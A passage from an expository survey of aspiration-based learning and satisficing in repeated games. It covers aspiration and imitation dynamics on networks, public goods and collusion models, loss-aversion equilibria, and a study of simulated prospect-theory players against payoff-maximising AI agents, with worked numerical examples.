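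Initial aspirations can have lasting effects in the prisoner's dilemma too. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) let players keep the same aspiration for a long series of plays and adjust it only before the next series. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable outcomes, and the players' initial aspirations influence which one they reach. The 1998 theorem avoids this dependence because aspirations in its model are subject to random shocks.

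### Slow adjusters as bargainers

When players disagree about which outcome is best, how quickly they update their aspirations affects who gets more. In Napel's game, a proposer makes a high or a low offer. A high offer gives both players 2. After a low offer, the responder can accept it, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, or reject it, which leaves both with nothing.

As in the 1998 theorem, disagreement almost disappears when trembles are rare and updating is slow, but both equal and unequal splits can persist. In a simulation with h = 0.2 and a tremble every 20 rounds on average, the players split equally in 62% of rounds, agreed on 3 and 1 in 37%, and disagreed in 1.5%.

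If the proposer aspires to 2.8 and the responder to 1.8, no outcome satisfies both. The proposer keeps making low offers and the responder keeps rejecting them until one of them is willing to settle for less.

| h for proposer and responder | Proposer would settle for 2 after | Responder would settle for 1 after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.2 | 7 rounds | 3 rounds | 3 and 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.05 | 2 rounds | 12 rounds | 2 and 2 |

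In both cases the player who adjusts more slowly gets their preferred outcome. Slower players had the same advantage in Napel's simulations, in which players sometimes change their actions sooner. If slow adjusters earn more and others copy them, slow adjustment could become common, which would make the theorem's assumption more plausible.

But Napel also found that frequent trembles benefit the player who makes them. An upward tremble can start a dispute that the player wins, while the other player usually does not notice a downward one. The theorem also assumes that trembles are rare, and the same reasoning makes that assumption less plausible.

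### Comparing oneself with the average

People may also judge their results by how well others are doing. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) studied a large population whose members play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round. Everyone has the same aspiration level, which follows a statistic such as the population's average payoff. Dissatisfied players switch strategies more often the further their payoffs fall below that level. If players are responsive enough, a constant fraction of the population, always less than half, cooperates in the long run.

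The running game shows where this limit comes from. If a fraction x cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 2x. Suppose everyone aspires to exactly that. The dissatisfied players are the cooperators who met a defector, who fall short by 1 + 2x, and the defectors who met another defector, who fall short by 2x. If the probability of switching is proportional to the shortfall, equal numbers switch in each direction when

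x(1 − x) × (1 + 2x) = (1 − x)² × 2x.

This gives x = ¼, so a quarter of the population cooperates and the average payoff is 1.5. Exploited cooperators always fall further short than disappointed defectors, so they switch more readily. Switches in the two directions can balance only if there are fewer exploited cooperators than disappointed defectors, which keeps cooperation below one half.

The outcome also depends on whom players compare themselves with. Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, considered players who meet at random and switch if they did worse in the last round than some other player. The whole population eventually cooperates if players compare themselves with the person they are about to play, but eventually defects if they compare themselves with an unrelated person.

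Suppose a defector who has just earned 4 meets a cooperator who has just earned 3. If the cooperator compares its payoff with the defector's, it switches to defection, both defect, and the first defector's next payoff is only 1. If the cooperator compares its payoff with someone else's, the defector may well find another cooperator to exploit.

Posch found the same contrast when players copy the action of someone who did better instead of just switching actions. Among players who copy unrelated people, cooperation falls from 50% to 38%, then 25%, then 13% over three rounds. Among those who copy their next partner, the share of players earning a payoff of 1 falls from 50% to 25%, then 6%, then 0.4%.

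### Firms that must earn the average profit

The average payoff has a very different effect when partners stay together. In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, Dixon (2000) modelled an economy of many identical markets, each with two competing firms. Investors expect every firm to earn at least the average profit in the long run. A firm tries a new strategy if its profit falls short of this aspiration, and otherwise keeps its current one.

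Dixon proved that if some markets are collusive at some point, the share of collusive markets approaches 100%. In the running game, cooperation stands for charging high prices and defection for undercutting. Suppose the firms collude in 10% of markets and undercut each other in the rest. The average profit is then 1.2, so the firms earning 1 are below average and experiment. If they choose at random, both choose high prices in a quarter of those markets, and the share of collusive markets rises to 32.5%, then 38%, then 45%. Collusive markets stay collusive because a profit of 3 is never below average.

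A firm could gain by undercutting its competitor, but the competitor would then fall below average and start to experiment too. The firms do not need to communicate or make an agreement. In Vega-Redondo and Palomino's population, by contrast, an exploiter moves on to a new partner before the last one reacts.

Dixon's result holds only under some restrictions. If firms aspire to the highest profit anyone has earned, which is 4 here, collusion no longer satisfies them. If T is above 6, a market where one firm exploits the other earns more in total than a collusive one, so a profit of 3 can fall below average. Firms that always experiment with the most profitable reply to their competitor never raise their prices, but even a small chance of trying something else restores the result.

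The assumption that all markets are identical is more of a problem for applying the theorem to a real economy. Two firms in an industry with high costs might earn less than the economy's average even if they colluded perfectly, so they would keep experimenting. This would matter less if firms compared themselves only with similar firms, as many researchers assume when they calculate social aspiration levels. The theorem also does not establish how long collusion takes to spread, and new competitors could enter the market in the meantime.

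### Aspiration learning in engineering

Engineers use aspiration learning to coordinate devices that have little information about one another. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, corrected the 1998 model and extended it to many players and many actions. They proved that in a broad class of coordination games, players spend an arbitrarily large share of their time at an efficient outcome if aspirations adjust slowly enough and experiments are rare enough. The prisoner's dilemma is outside this class because exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

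One example is a wireless network in which each device chooses its own links. A device gains 1 for every other device whose messages can reach it and loses c for each link it sets up. With three devices and c = 0.5, a ring gives each device 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If two devices connect only through the third, the one in the middle needs two links and gets 2 − 1 = 1. The devices can find the ring by keeping links that give a high enough payoff and changing those that do not, without knowing the whole network's structure.

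In another example, several devices share a channel that only one can use successfully at a time. Each efficient outcome has a different winner. Chasparis and colleagues showed that if the game is the same for every device, all devices using aspiration learning succeed equally often in the long run.

Computer scientists have also simplified the 1998 rule into the *S-algorithm*, which Crandall and Goodrich (2008) analysed in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*. The algorithm repeats an action if its payoff meets the aspiration level and otherwise picks one at random from all available actions. The aspiration follows the usual updating formula, but without trembles. The programmer therefore sets the initial aspiration high, so that the algorithm rejects poor outcomes while it searches and gradually lowers its aspiration. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, copies of the algorithm reach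 an efficient outcome if their initial aspirations are all high enough.

The weakness of this algorithm is that it lowers its aspiration after bad payoffs even if an opponent causes them on purpose. Suppose one of ten actions always yields 1, and an opponent can make each of the others yield anything from 0 to 0.8. The opponent sets their payoffs to 0 until the algorithm's aspiration has fallen below 0.8, and to 0.8 from then on. With h = 0.05, the aspiration takes about five rounds to fall from 1 to below 0.8. More than half the time, the algorithm does not try the action that yields 1 during those rounds or the next one. It then accepts 0.8 forever, although it could have had 1.

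Crandall and Goodrich confirmed that the S-algorithm cannot guarantee the safe payoff in every game. Their improved version, SALT, restores trembles and learns to direct them toward aspiration levels that have led to high payoffs. They proved that it earns nearly the safe payoff in the long run in every game, whatever the opponents do. In the example, a tremble that raised the aspiration from 0.8 to 1 would make the algorithm dissatisfied again and give it another chance to find the safe action. The opponent could drive the aspiration down again, but with repeated trembles the algorithm would eventually find the safe action.

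## Population models: judging one's own payoff against copying others

The firms in Dixon's model and the players in Vega-Redondo and Palomino's base their aspirations on what others earn. Many other population models give each player a fixed aspiration level and make switching partly random. Theorists use these models to compare how strategies spread when players judge their own payoffs and when they copy others who are doing better.

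### Two rules for changing strategy

In *aspiration dynamics*, one randomly chosen player at a time compares their payoff π with their aspiration level A. They switch to the other strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(A − π))).

In *imitation dynamics*, the chosen player compares π with the payoff π′ of another randomly chosen player, and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))).

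The formulas differ only in that another player's payoff replaces the aspiration level. The *selection intensity* β measures how strongly payoffs affect the decision. The table shows the first formula's results for a player with A = 2.

| β | Switches after a payoff of 1 | Switches after a payoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

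The rule is win-stay lose-shift when β is very large. Under *weak selection*, where β is close to zero, the player is almost equally likely to stay or switch.

A player who uses the first rule needs to know only their own payoff and that another strategy exists, while a copier has to find out what someone else did and earned. Copiers also cannot bring back a strategy that has disappeared. If everyone in the running game defects, cooperation never returns unless the modeller adds random mutations. Under the first rule, a defector with A = 2 and β = 1 is dissatisfied with a payoff of 1 and switches to cooperation 73% of the time.

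### The condition under weak selection

Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, worked out which of two strategies becomes more common when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose strategy X earns a against itself and b against strategy Y, while Y earns c against X and d against itself. Under weak selection, X is the more common strategy in the long run if

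a + b > c + d.

For cooperation in the running game (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the left side is 3 + 0 = 3 and the right side is 4 + 1 = 5, so defection prevails. Defection prevails in every prisoner's dilemma, because T is larger than R and P is larger than S.

Players who choose almost at random use each strategy about half the time, independently of one another, so anyone's partner is about equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 2.5, so players are a little more satisfied when they defect and keep defecting a little longer. The aspiration level A doesn't affect this comparison, because players subtract it from both averages.

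"Prevails" here means only that more than half of the players defect. In a large population playing the running game, the share of cooperators is about ½ − β/8 when β is small. The next table gives the share at two selection intensities.

| Aspiration level | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% | 31% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 40% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 49% |

The aspiration level has little effect on cooperation at β = 0.1 but a considerable effect at β = 1, where defection is still more common at all three aspiration levels. Players who aspire to 5 are always dissatisfied and keep switching, so cooperation stays near one half.

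Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics*, cite reference points and satisficing as signs that people decide by a rule of this kind. The connection is loose, because under weak selection a satisfied player drops a strategy almost as often as a dissatisfied one. The rule resembles satisficing only when β is fairly large, and the theorem does not cover that case.

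### Different people on different networks

In most real populations, people meet some individuals more than others and have different aspirations. Wu and Zhou proved in *Individualised aspiration dynamics* (2018) that differences in aspirations do not change which strategy prevails under weak selection, at least on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

The proof first shows that the condition for X to prevail is a weighted sum of the game's payoffs and everyone's aspiration levels, with weights that depend on neither. If every payoff is zero, X and Y differ only in name, so they must be equally common whatever the players' aspiration levels. This is possible only if every aspiration level has a weight of zero. Since the weights are the same in all games, aspiration levels never affect the condition.

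Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, extended the result to any weighted network, where some pairs interact more often than others. Players receive the average payoff from their interactions and may have different switching formulas, as long as a bigger shortfall always makes switching more likely. The condition is still a + b > c + d.

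They tested the prediction in simulations with 1,000 players on three kinds of network, including one in which a few players have very many neighbours. With b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, strategy X should become the more common strategy when a rises above 6, and it did on every network. But these simulations used β = 0.01, and at that intensity cooperation in the running game would be about 49.9% instead of 50%. The prediction is therefore reliable, but the difference it predicts is very small.

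Copying makes the network important because it creates clusters. A cooperator whose neighbours copy them ends up next to other cooperators and earns R more often. The condition for X to prevail becomes

σa + b > c + σd,

where σ depends on the network, the size of the population and the way players copy. Cooperation in the running game needs σ to be above 2. Under aspiration dynamics σ is always 1, since players who switch almost at random do not form clusters.

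Small details of the copying process can decide whether cooperation prevails. On networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, cooperation can prevail if a random player dies and the neighbours compete to fill the place, but not if a successful player reproduces first and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. Zhou and colleagues found that cooperation does not prevail on any weighted network under the copying formula given above.

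They also examined all 112 connected networks of six players. Giving just one player a different copying formula changed the payoff at which the two strategies tied, but giving each player a different formula for judging their own payoff did not.

### Why fixed partners do not rescue cooperation here

In the 1998 theorem, pairs of players who meet repeatedly and adjust their aspirations slowly cooperate most of the time. Neighbours on a network also meet repeatedly, but defection prevails among them. One reason is weak selection, under which players hardly react to payoffs and so cannot deter one another from defecting.

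Timing also matters. Suppose two linked players with A = 2 are both defecting. In a repeated game both would switch to cooperation together and get 3, but in aspiration dynamics only one revises at a time. That player switches to cooperation and gets 0, while the other gets 4 and is content. At the next opportunity the cooperator goes back to defecting. With β = 1, each player cooperates about 40% of the time, and increasing β reduces this toward one third. Imhof and colleagues found the same weakness in win-stay lose-shift when players move in turn.

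### Defectors who expect more

The weak-selection result assumes that a player's aspiration level stays the same when they change strategy. Zhou and colleagues also considered players who aspire to one amount while using X and another while using Y. X then prevails if

a + b > c + d − 2(A_Y − A_X).

In the running example, cooperation prevails if players aspire to over 1 point more when they defect than when they cooperate. If they aspire to 1 point when cooperating and 2.5 when defecting, for instance, cooperators earn on average 0.5 more than they aspire to, and defectors earn exactly what they aspire to. Cooperators are then more satisfied and switch less often.

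Defectors might expect more than cooperators because they usually get more. But if cooperators aspired to their average payoff of 1.5 and defectors to theirs of 2.5, the difference would be exactly 1 and the two strategies would tie. For cooperation to be favored, defectors would have to expect more than their average, or cooperators less than theirs.

### Groups of more than two

In two-player games, aspiration dynamics and a wide class of copying rules favour the same strategy under weak selection when the population is well mixed. Du and colleagues found that this no longer holds in games with more than two players.

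Let D(k) be how much more a cooperator earns than a defector when k of the other members cooperate. In a group of three, cooperation prevails under aspiration dynamics if D(0) + 2D(1) + D(2) is positive, and under copying if D(0) + D(1) + D(2) is positive. D(1) counts double under aspiration dynamics because players choose almost at random, so the other two are twice as likely to include one cooperator as none. Under copying, the three terms have equal weight because the population drifts between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, and each stage along the way counts equally.

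The difference can be large. Suppose ten people each have some money and can contribute all of it or none. If at least m of them contribute, the total is multiplied by r and shared equally among all ten, and non-contributors also keep their own money. If fewer than m contribute, everybody ends up with nothing. The table shows how large r must be for contributing to prevail.

| Contributors needed (m) | Judging one's own payoff | Copying |
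|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 9.7 | above 8 |
| 4 | above 5.3 | above 6 |
| 7 | above 0.7 | above 3 |

When the group needs seven contributors, players who judge their own payoffs contribute more than half the time, even if r is slightly below 1 and so the pot shrinks. When players choose almost at random, exactly six others in a player's group often contribute, and that player's contribution then prevents everyone from losing everything.

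Which rule is better for cooperation depends on the game. Copying does better in a group version of the *snowdrift game*, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone and volunteers share the cost. In a group of five, volunteering prevails under copying if the benefit is more than about 2.3 times the cost, whereas under aspiration dynamics the benefit has to be more than 6.2 times the cost.

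### Unequal contributors and the limit on copying

In an ordinary *public goods game*, the players' contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally among all N players, with no minimum number of contributors. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) studied a version in which some players contribute more than others, and proved a limit on how much copiers cooperate.

Suppose there are four players and r = 6. A player who contributes $10 adds $60 to the pot, so each player receives $15. The contributor is $5 better off than if they had kept the money. But the other three are each $15 better off, so a contributor who compares payoffs sees people who are $10 ahead and tends to copy them. The copier misses that the others' $15 came from the copier's own contribution.

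The theorem applies to any two-action game in which every defector always earns more than every cooperator, provided that random mutations favour neither action. In such a game, the long-run average share of cooperators under copying cannot exceed one half. Foster and colleagues prove this by comparing the game with one in which all payoffs are equal, so the two actions differ only in name and each has an average share of one half. Giving defectors higher payoffs makes players more likely to copy defection and less likely to copy cooperation, which can only lower the share of cooperators.

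The result applies to both the copying formula used above and the process in Imhof and colleagues' model, in which higher earners have more offspring. With the copying formula, raising r has no effect on how much people contribute, because everyone receives the same share of the pot and that share cancels out when two players compare payoffs.

Foster and colleagues also tested aspiration dynamics and *introspection dynamics*, two rules under which players look only at their own results. In introspection dynamics, a player compares their payoff with what the other action would have earned them. Across groups of two to eight players, cooperation never exceeded one half under either copying rule, each tested with 28,000 combinations of parameters. Under both self-judging rules, cooperation exceeded one half in 90% of the combinations with r above N and in none with r below N.

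This agrees with the weak-selection result. In a public goods game, each dollar contributed changes the contributor's own payoff by r/N − 1 dollars, whatever the others do. Du and colleagues' condition therefore holds only when r is above N. Contributing then earns the contributor more than keeping the money, so the game is no longer a social dilemma in the sense that the prisoner's dilemma is. Self-judging players favor contributing when selfish calculation would also lead people to contribute. When r is below N, they mostly fail to contribute, just as copiers do.

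Even when r exceeds N, the advantage of aspiration dynamics can be slight. In simulations with 100 players and r = 130, introspection raised cooperation clearly above one half, but aspiration dynamics raised it only just above, and the margin narrowed as the group grew. The aspiration level probably explains much of this. Players aspired to 140, but each player's share would be about 130 if half of the money went into the pot, so contributors and non-contributors were both dissatisfied and switched almost every time.

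### When players react strongly

The theorems on networks have little bearing on players who reliably keep a strategy that satisfies them and drop one that does not. Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, analysed such players in a very large population where everyone plays everyone else. One of their cases is equivalent to the running game with A = 2. When a fraction x of the population cooperates, cooperators again average 3x and defectors 3x + 1.

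| Share cooperating | Cooperators | Defectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | dissatisfied | dissatisfied | cooperation rises to 1/3 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | dissatisfied | satisfied | cooperation falls to 1/3 |
| above 2/3 | satisfied | satisfied | nobody changes |

If 80% of this population cooperates at the start, that share lasts indefinitely. Cooperators get an average payoff of 2.4, which is enough to satisfy them, so they keep cooperating even though defectors average 3.4. If 60% cooperate at the start, the share falls to a third.

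Du and colleagues found in numerical examples that the weak-selection condition also predicted the more common strategy when selection was strong. Randomness in players' choices reconciles the two findings. If players occasionally switch when satisfied or stay when dissatisfied, a population with 80% cooperation eventually leaves that state, and its long-run average no longer depends on where it started. But with β = 50, a cooperator whose payoff averages 2.4 switches only about twice in a billion opportunities, so an experiment would end long before the population's behavior reflected that average.

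### Dissatisfied players who copy a neighbour

The two rules can also be combined, so that players change strategy only when dissatisfied, and do so by copying others. *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) simulates players on a square grid who each play with their four nearest neighbours. Satisfied players keep their strategy, while dissatisfied players pick a neighbour at random and usually copy that neighbour if the neighbour has earned more.

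Liu and colleagues used R = 1, P = S = 0 and a temptation payoff T above 1. A cooperator's total payoff is therefore the number of cooperating neighbours, from 0 to 4, and a defector earns T for each cooperating neighbour. Half the players cooperated at the start. The table shows how the long-run result depended on the total payoff players aspired to.

| Total aspired to | Share cooperating | Range of T |
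|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | any |
| 0.8 | 47% | any |
| 1.6 | 70% | up to 1.6 |
| 2.4 | almost 100% | up to 1.2 |
| 3.2 | almost none | even just above 1 |

Most of these numbers follow from counting neighbours. With an aspiration of 0.8, only cooperators with four defecting neighbours stop cooperating. About one player in 32 starts in that position, which accounts for the drop in cooperation from 50% to 47%.

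With an aspiration of 1.6, a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours to be satisfied. Each member of a two-by-two block of cooperators has two and earns 2. If T is 1.2, a defector beside the block earns only 1.2, is dissatisfied, and may copy the neighbouring cooperator, who earns more. The block can grow this way until cooperators are the majority. If T is above 1.6, the same defector is satisfied and keeps defecting, so cooperation stops spreading. With an aspiration of 3.2, even a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours is dissatisfied, and defectors break up the blocks.

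When players are never satisfied, the model is ordinary copying, and cooperators survive only if T is below 1.05. Being content with a moderate payoff therefore keeps cooperators from copying a richer defector. Cooperation can exceed one half here despite Foster and colleagues' theorem because the grid violates the theorem's main assumption. Cooperators inside a block earn more than defectors who have few cooperators to exploit.

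Liu and colleagues got similar results with different grid sizes and when players revised in random order instead of all at once. But the result depends heavily on aspirations staying fixed. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner’s dilemma game*, used nearly the same model but moved each player's aspiration 1% of the way toward the latest payoff after every round. With an initial aspiration of 1.6 and T below 1.6, cooperation was almost zero, compared with 70% in Liu and colleagues' model.

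Cooperation grew for about the first 100 rounds, as it does with fixed aspirations. Meanwhile, cooperators in the middle of a block earned 4 every round, so their aspirations rose toward 4. When one neighbour defected, their payoff fell to 3, below their aspiration, and they became likely to copy the defector. If they did, their own neighbours' payoffs fell short too. With T = 1.2, cooperation had a chance of surviving only if more than 95% of the players cooperated at the start. Slow updating therefore destroys cooperation on this grid, although it helps two players to cooperate in the 1998 theorem.

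### Satisfied players who defect

Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, changed what players do when they are satisfied. They listed all 16 rules that choose a player's next action from the current action and whether its payoff was good enough. They kept only rules with two properties they considered psychologically intuitive: satisfied players act differently from dissatisfied ones, and satisfied players defect, because cooperating has a cost. The only rule with both properties is to defect when satisfied and cooperate when dissatisfied.

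| Current state | Win-stay lose-shift | Lim and Wittek's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied cooperator | cooperates | defects |
| Dissatisfied cooperator | defects | cooperates |
| Satisfied defector | defects | defects |
| Dissatisfied defector | cooperates | cooperates |

The probabilistic version of this rule makes cooperation the majority choice if the aspiration level, A, is high enough. In the running game, A must be above 2, the average payoff when half of the population cooperates. Under standard aspiration dynamics, no aspiration level makes cooperation the majority choice in Lim and Wittek's game.

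If players react strongly and A is above 3.5, nearly everyone cooperates. They each earn about 3, which is less than A, so they are disappointed and go on cooperating. It is odd for disappointment to sustain cooperation. The rule is also not satisficing, because players abandon an action when it is good enough. Lim and Wittek's two properties are plausible, but so is the opposite idea that people repeat what has worked.

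### How much weight the simulations can bear

With the same payoffs and starting aspirations, the grid produces 70% cooperation or almost none, depending on whether aspirations move by 1% a round. Changing what satisfied cooperators do can turn a minority of cooperators into a majority. We therefore can't infer a rate of human cooperation from such a model without evidence that people follow its particular rules. The simulations are more useful for finding mechanisms, such as contentment that protects a block of cooperators, and what makes them fail.

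In many models, cooperation is highest at intermediate aspirations. *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026) describes this pattern among simulated firms that can leave or rejoin a network, under rules that mix payoffs with conformity. Foster and colleagues found the same pattern in aspiration dynamics when r was above N.

Some of this agreement is expected in any model with a threshold, because cooperators' and defectors' payoffs all fall above a very low aspiration level and below a very high one. "Intermediate" also means different amounts in different games, so the pattern does not give researchers a specific level to look for in people.

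Zhou and colleagues suggest testing what information people use by controlling what players can see during a game, or by recording what they ask to see. If players cannot see anyone else's payoff, they cannot copy the highest earner, but they can still judge whether their own payoff is good enough.

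## Games between loss-averse players and between players who accept good-enough actions

Players in aspiration dynamics react to payoffs they have already received. In equilibrium analysis, theorists instead look for combinations of strategies in which no player wants to switch, given what the others are doing. They have added both reference points and good-enough rules to this analysis.

### Reference points that match expectations

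Loss aversion is easy to add to a game once the theorist has chosen a reference point r. A payoff x below r then has a utility of

x − (λ − 1)(r − x),

and a payoff at or above r keeps its original value. With λ = 2 and r = 3, for example, a payoff of 1 has a utility of 1 − 2 = −1.

If a player's reference point r is what the player expects to get, it depends on how everyone will play, which in turn depends on r. Shalev (2000), in *Loss aversion equilibrium*, solved for strategies and reference points together. In the resulting equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, and each player's reference point equals the average utility the player gets from the game.

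In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting remains the better reply no matter how loss-averse the players are. Loss aversion can matter when players use *mixed strategies*, in which they choose between actions at random, because each action is then a gamble.

In an earlier draft of *Loss Aversion Equilibrium*, Shalev (1997) worked through a game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers boxing and the second prefers ballet.

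| First player's choice | Second chooses boxing | Second chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Ballet | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |

Going to the same event is an equilibrium with or without loss aversion. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the second player, without loss aversion, chooses boxing one-third of the time. The first player then has a one-third chance of getting 2 from boxing or a two-thirds chance of getting 1 from ballet, so either choice gives an average payoff of 2/3.

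Suppose the first player has λ = 2 and a reference point of 2/3. An evening alone then has a utility of −2/3, so the expected utility is 0.22 for boxing and 0.44 for ballet, the safer choice. The first player would always choose ballet, so the old mixture is no longer an equilibrium.

To find the new one, let q be the probability that the second player chooses boxing. Both of the first player's actions must have a utility equal to the reference point:

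2q − r(1 − q) = r and (1 − q) − rq = r.

The solution is q ≈ 0.372 and r ≈ 0.457. The first player's loss aversion therefore changes what the second player does. If both have λ = 2, they meet on 46.7% of evenings instead of 44.4%, and each averages 0.70 points instead of 0.67. But their utility is lower, at 0.46, because evenings alone now count as losses.

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Loss-averse players still choose heads half the time, because both actions give them the same even chance of winning. An experimenter therefore could not detect loss aversion from their choices alone.

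A player can even gain by seeming loss-averse. Driesen, Perea and Peters (2010), in *On loss aversion in bimatrix games*, worked out when this happens in two-action games with only a mixed equilibrium. Suppose the first player gets 4 from one action and 2 from the other if the second player goes left, and 0 and 1 if the second player goes right. In equilibrium, the second player goes left one-third of the time, and the first player averages 1.33. If the second player wrongly believes that the first has λ = 2, they go left half the time. The first player then averages 2 from one action and 1.5 from the other, so the mistake helps the first player either way. In other games, the same kind of mistake can hurt the first player.

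In a repeated game, the reference point can also be the previous round's payoff, as in *Loss Aversion in Repeated Games* (Shalev, 1998). With the formula above and λ = 2, two players who take turns exploiting each other in the running prisoner's dilemma example would average 2 points a round, but their average utility would be zero because each player's payoff drops from 4 to 0 every second round. Steady mutual defection would give each player a utility of 1 per round.

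### Why an equilibrium may not exist

Shalev proved that every game has a loss-aversion equilibrium if players set their reference points at the start and keep them. If reference points change during play, such an equilibrium may not exist, even with a single player.

Suppose someone with λ = 2 can take a safe 8 or a risky course that pays nothing half the time. If the risky course succeeds, they choose between 21 for certain and an even chance of 40 or 10. The table gives the utility of each plan when the reference point matches the plan's prospects at that moment.

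| Plan | Judged at the start | Judged after success |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 8 | – |
| Risky course, then 21 for certain | 7 | 21 |
| Risky course, then the gamble | 8.33 | 20 |

At the start, the best plan is to take the risky course and then gamble. The chance of getting nothing keeps the reference point low, so 10 would not feel like a loss. If that course succeeds, 10 would feel like a loss, and the person now prefers 21 for certain. No plan is therefore best both at the start and after the success.

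An equilibrium can also disappear because the reference point jumps. Driesen and colleagues studied cautious players whose reference point is the best payoff they can secure against the actions their opponent might actually use. In one three-action game, a reference point of 0 leads to an equilibrium in which the opponent never uses the third action. The player can then secure 4, so the reference point rises to 4. But this leads to an equilibrium in which the opponent uses all three actions, and the reference point falls back to 0. Driesen and colleagues showed that this cannot happen if either player has at most two actions.

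The full version of prospect theory creates a different difficulty, because its decision weights can make people dislike choosing at random. With the usual estimates for these weights, and value proportional to money, a 50% chance of $100 is worth the same as $42 for certain, but picking one of the two at random is worth only about $40.75. A person who is indifferent between two actions may therefore refuse to choose between them at random, and a game whose only equilibrium would otherwise be mixed can have no equilibrium.

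Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, used the *equilibrium in beliefs*, a solution concept from a thesis by Leclerc. Its probabilities describe what others think a player will do, and the player need not randomise. It requires only that every action the others consider possible is a best choice for that player. In the example, an opponent could think the person is equally likely to choose the coin flip or the $42, even though the person would never choose between them at random. Leclerc proved that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game if reference points respond smoothly to how people play.

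### Simulated humans and AI agents

Waldner and colleagues simulated matches of 50,000 rounds between "humans", which were computer programs with prospect-theory preferences, and AI agents, which were programs that maximised expected payoffs. The AI agents learned by simple trial and error. Some of the "humans" also learned by trial and error, while others knew the payoffs from the start.

In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairs settled on mutual defection. In matching pennies, some players chose one side of the coin up to nine times as often as the other, yet opponents earned about the same. Learning humans did worse in the boxing-and-ballet game, where they never earned more than an AI opponent. In chicken, where both players lose heavily if neither gives way, neither had a clear advantage.

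When two informed humans played chicken, they crashed in every round because the program made each assume that the other would respond to its choice by giving way. An expected-utility player with the same belief would crash too. The learning humans also differed from the AI agents in how they learned, so their results do not isolate the effect of prospect theory.

One of the games was meant to have no equilibrium for prospect-theory players, and Waldner and colleagues took the players' failure to mix as confirmation. But with the payoffs they used, the first player does better with one action whatever the second does (2 instead of 0, or 0 instead of −1). The game therefore has an ordinary equilibrium without mixing. This also explains why two expected-utility agents settled on fixed actions, which Waldner and colleagues attributed to noise.

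Prospect theory can also reduce the number of equilibria. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2025), in *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria*, modelled electricity users who benefit when their total consumption is close to a target. Suppose two similar users should together consume 2 units less than planned. If they care only about average payoffs, any division of the 2 units can be an equilibrium. But an unequal division exposes them to different amounts of price risk, and with one particular curved value function, only the equal division is an equilibrium. This function is smooth and makes users cautious at every payoff level, so the result concerns risk aversion more than loss aversion.

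### When the game itself evolves

In the models so far, strategies change but the payoffs are fixed. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2026) lets the game change as well. It treats a norm as a shared understanding of which game people are playing. For example, colleagues may see promotion as a contest or as a reward for the team's success.

Mengesha and colleagues rescale every two-action game so that the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Two numbers then describe the game: U, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, and V, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma used as the running example has U = −0.5 and V = 1.5. The model scores each game by its average payoff when partners may be playing any of the other games, and the population moves toward games with higher scores.

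| How people value payoffs | Where the population comes to rest |
|---|---|
| No risk or loss aversion | coordination games |
| Risk aversion only | the prisoner's dilemma or *deadlock*, where both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation |
| Prospect theory, with loss aversion | coordination games |

Risk-averse people favour games in which defection is safe whatever the other person does. Loss aversion makes it more important to avoid results below the reference point, which favours games where people do well by cooperating. Simulations with 200 individuals gave similar results.

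Loss aversion does not fully explain the return to coordination, because the second and third populations also use different utility formulas. The prospect-theory population also moves to deadlock, rather than returning to coordination, when people are both very risk-averse and very precise in choosing the better action. The label "zero-sum" is loose, since none of the games in the model is fully zero-sum. Mengesha and colleagues predict that loss-averse people should hold weaker zero-sum beliefs and risk-averse people stronger ones, but they have not tested this.

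### Using one of the k best replies

Loss-averse players still look for the best reply. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) relaxes that requirement. In a *satisficing equilibrium*, every player uses one of their k best actions given what the others are doing, where k can differ between players. If k = 1 for everyone, this is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors has no such Nash equilibrium, because the loser always wants to change. The ranking of replies shows what happens with k = 2.

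| Opponent plays | Best reply | Second-best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | paper | rock | scissors |
| paper | scissors | paper | rock |
| scissors | rock | scissors | paper |

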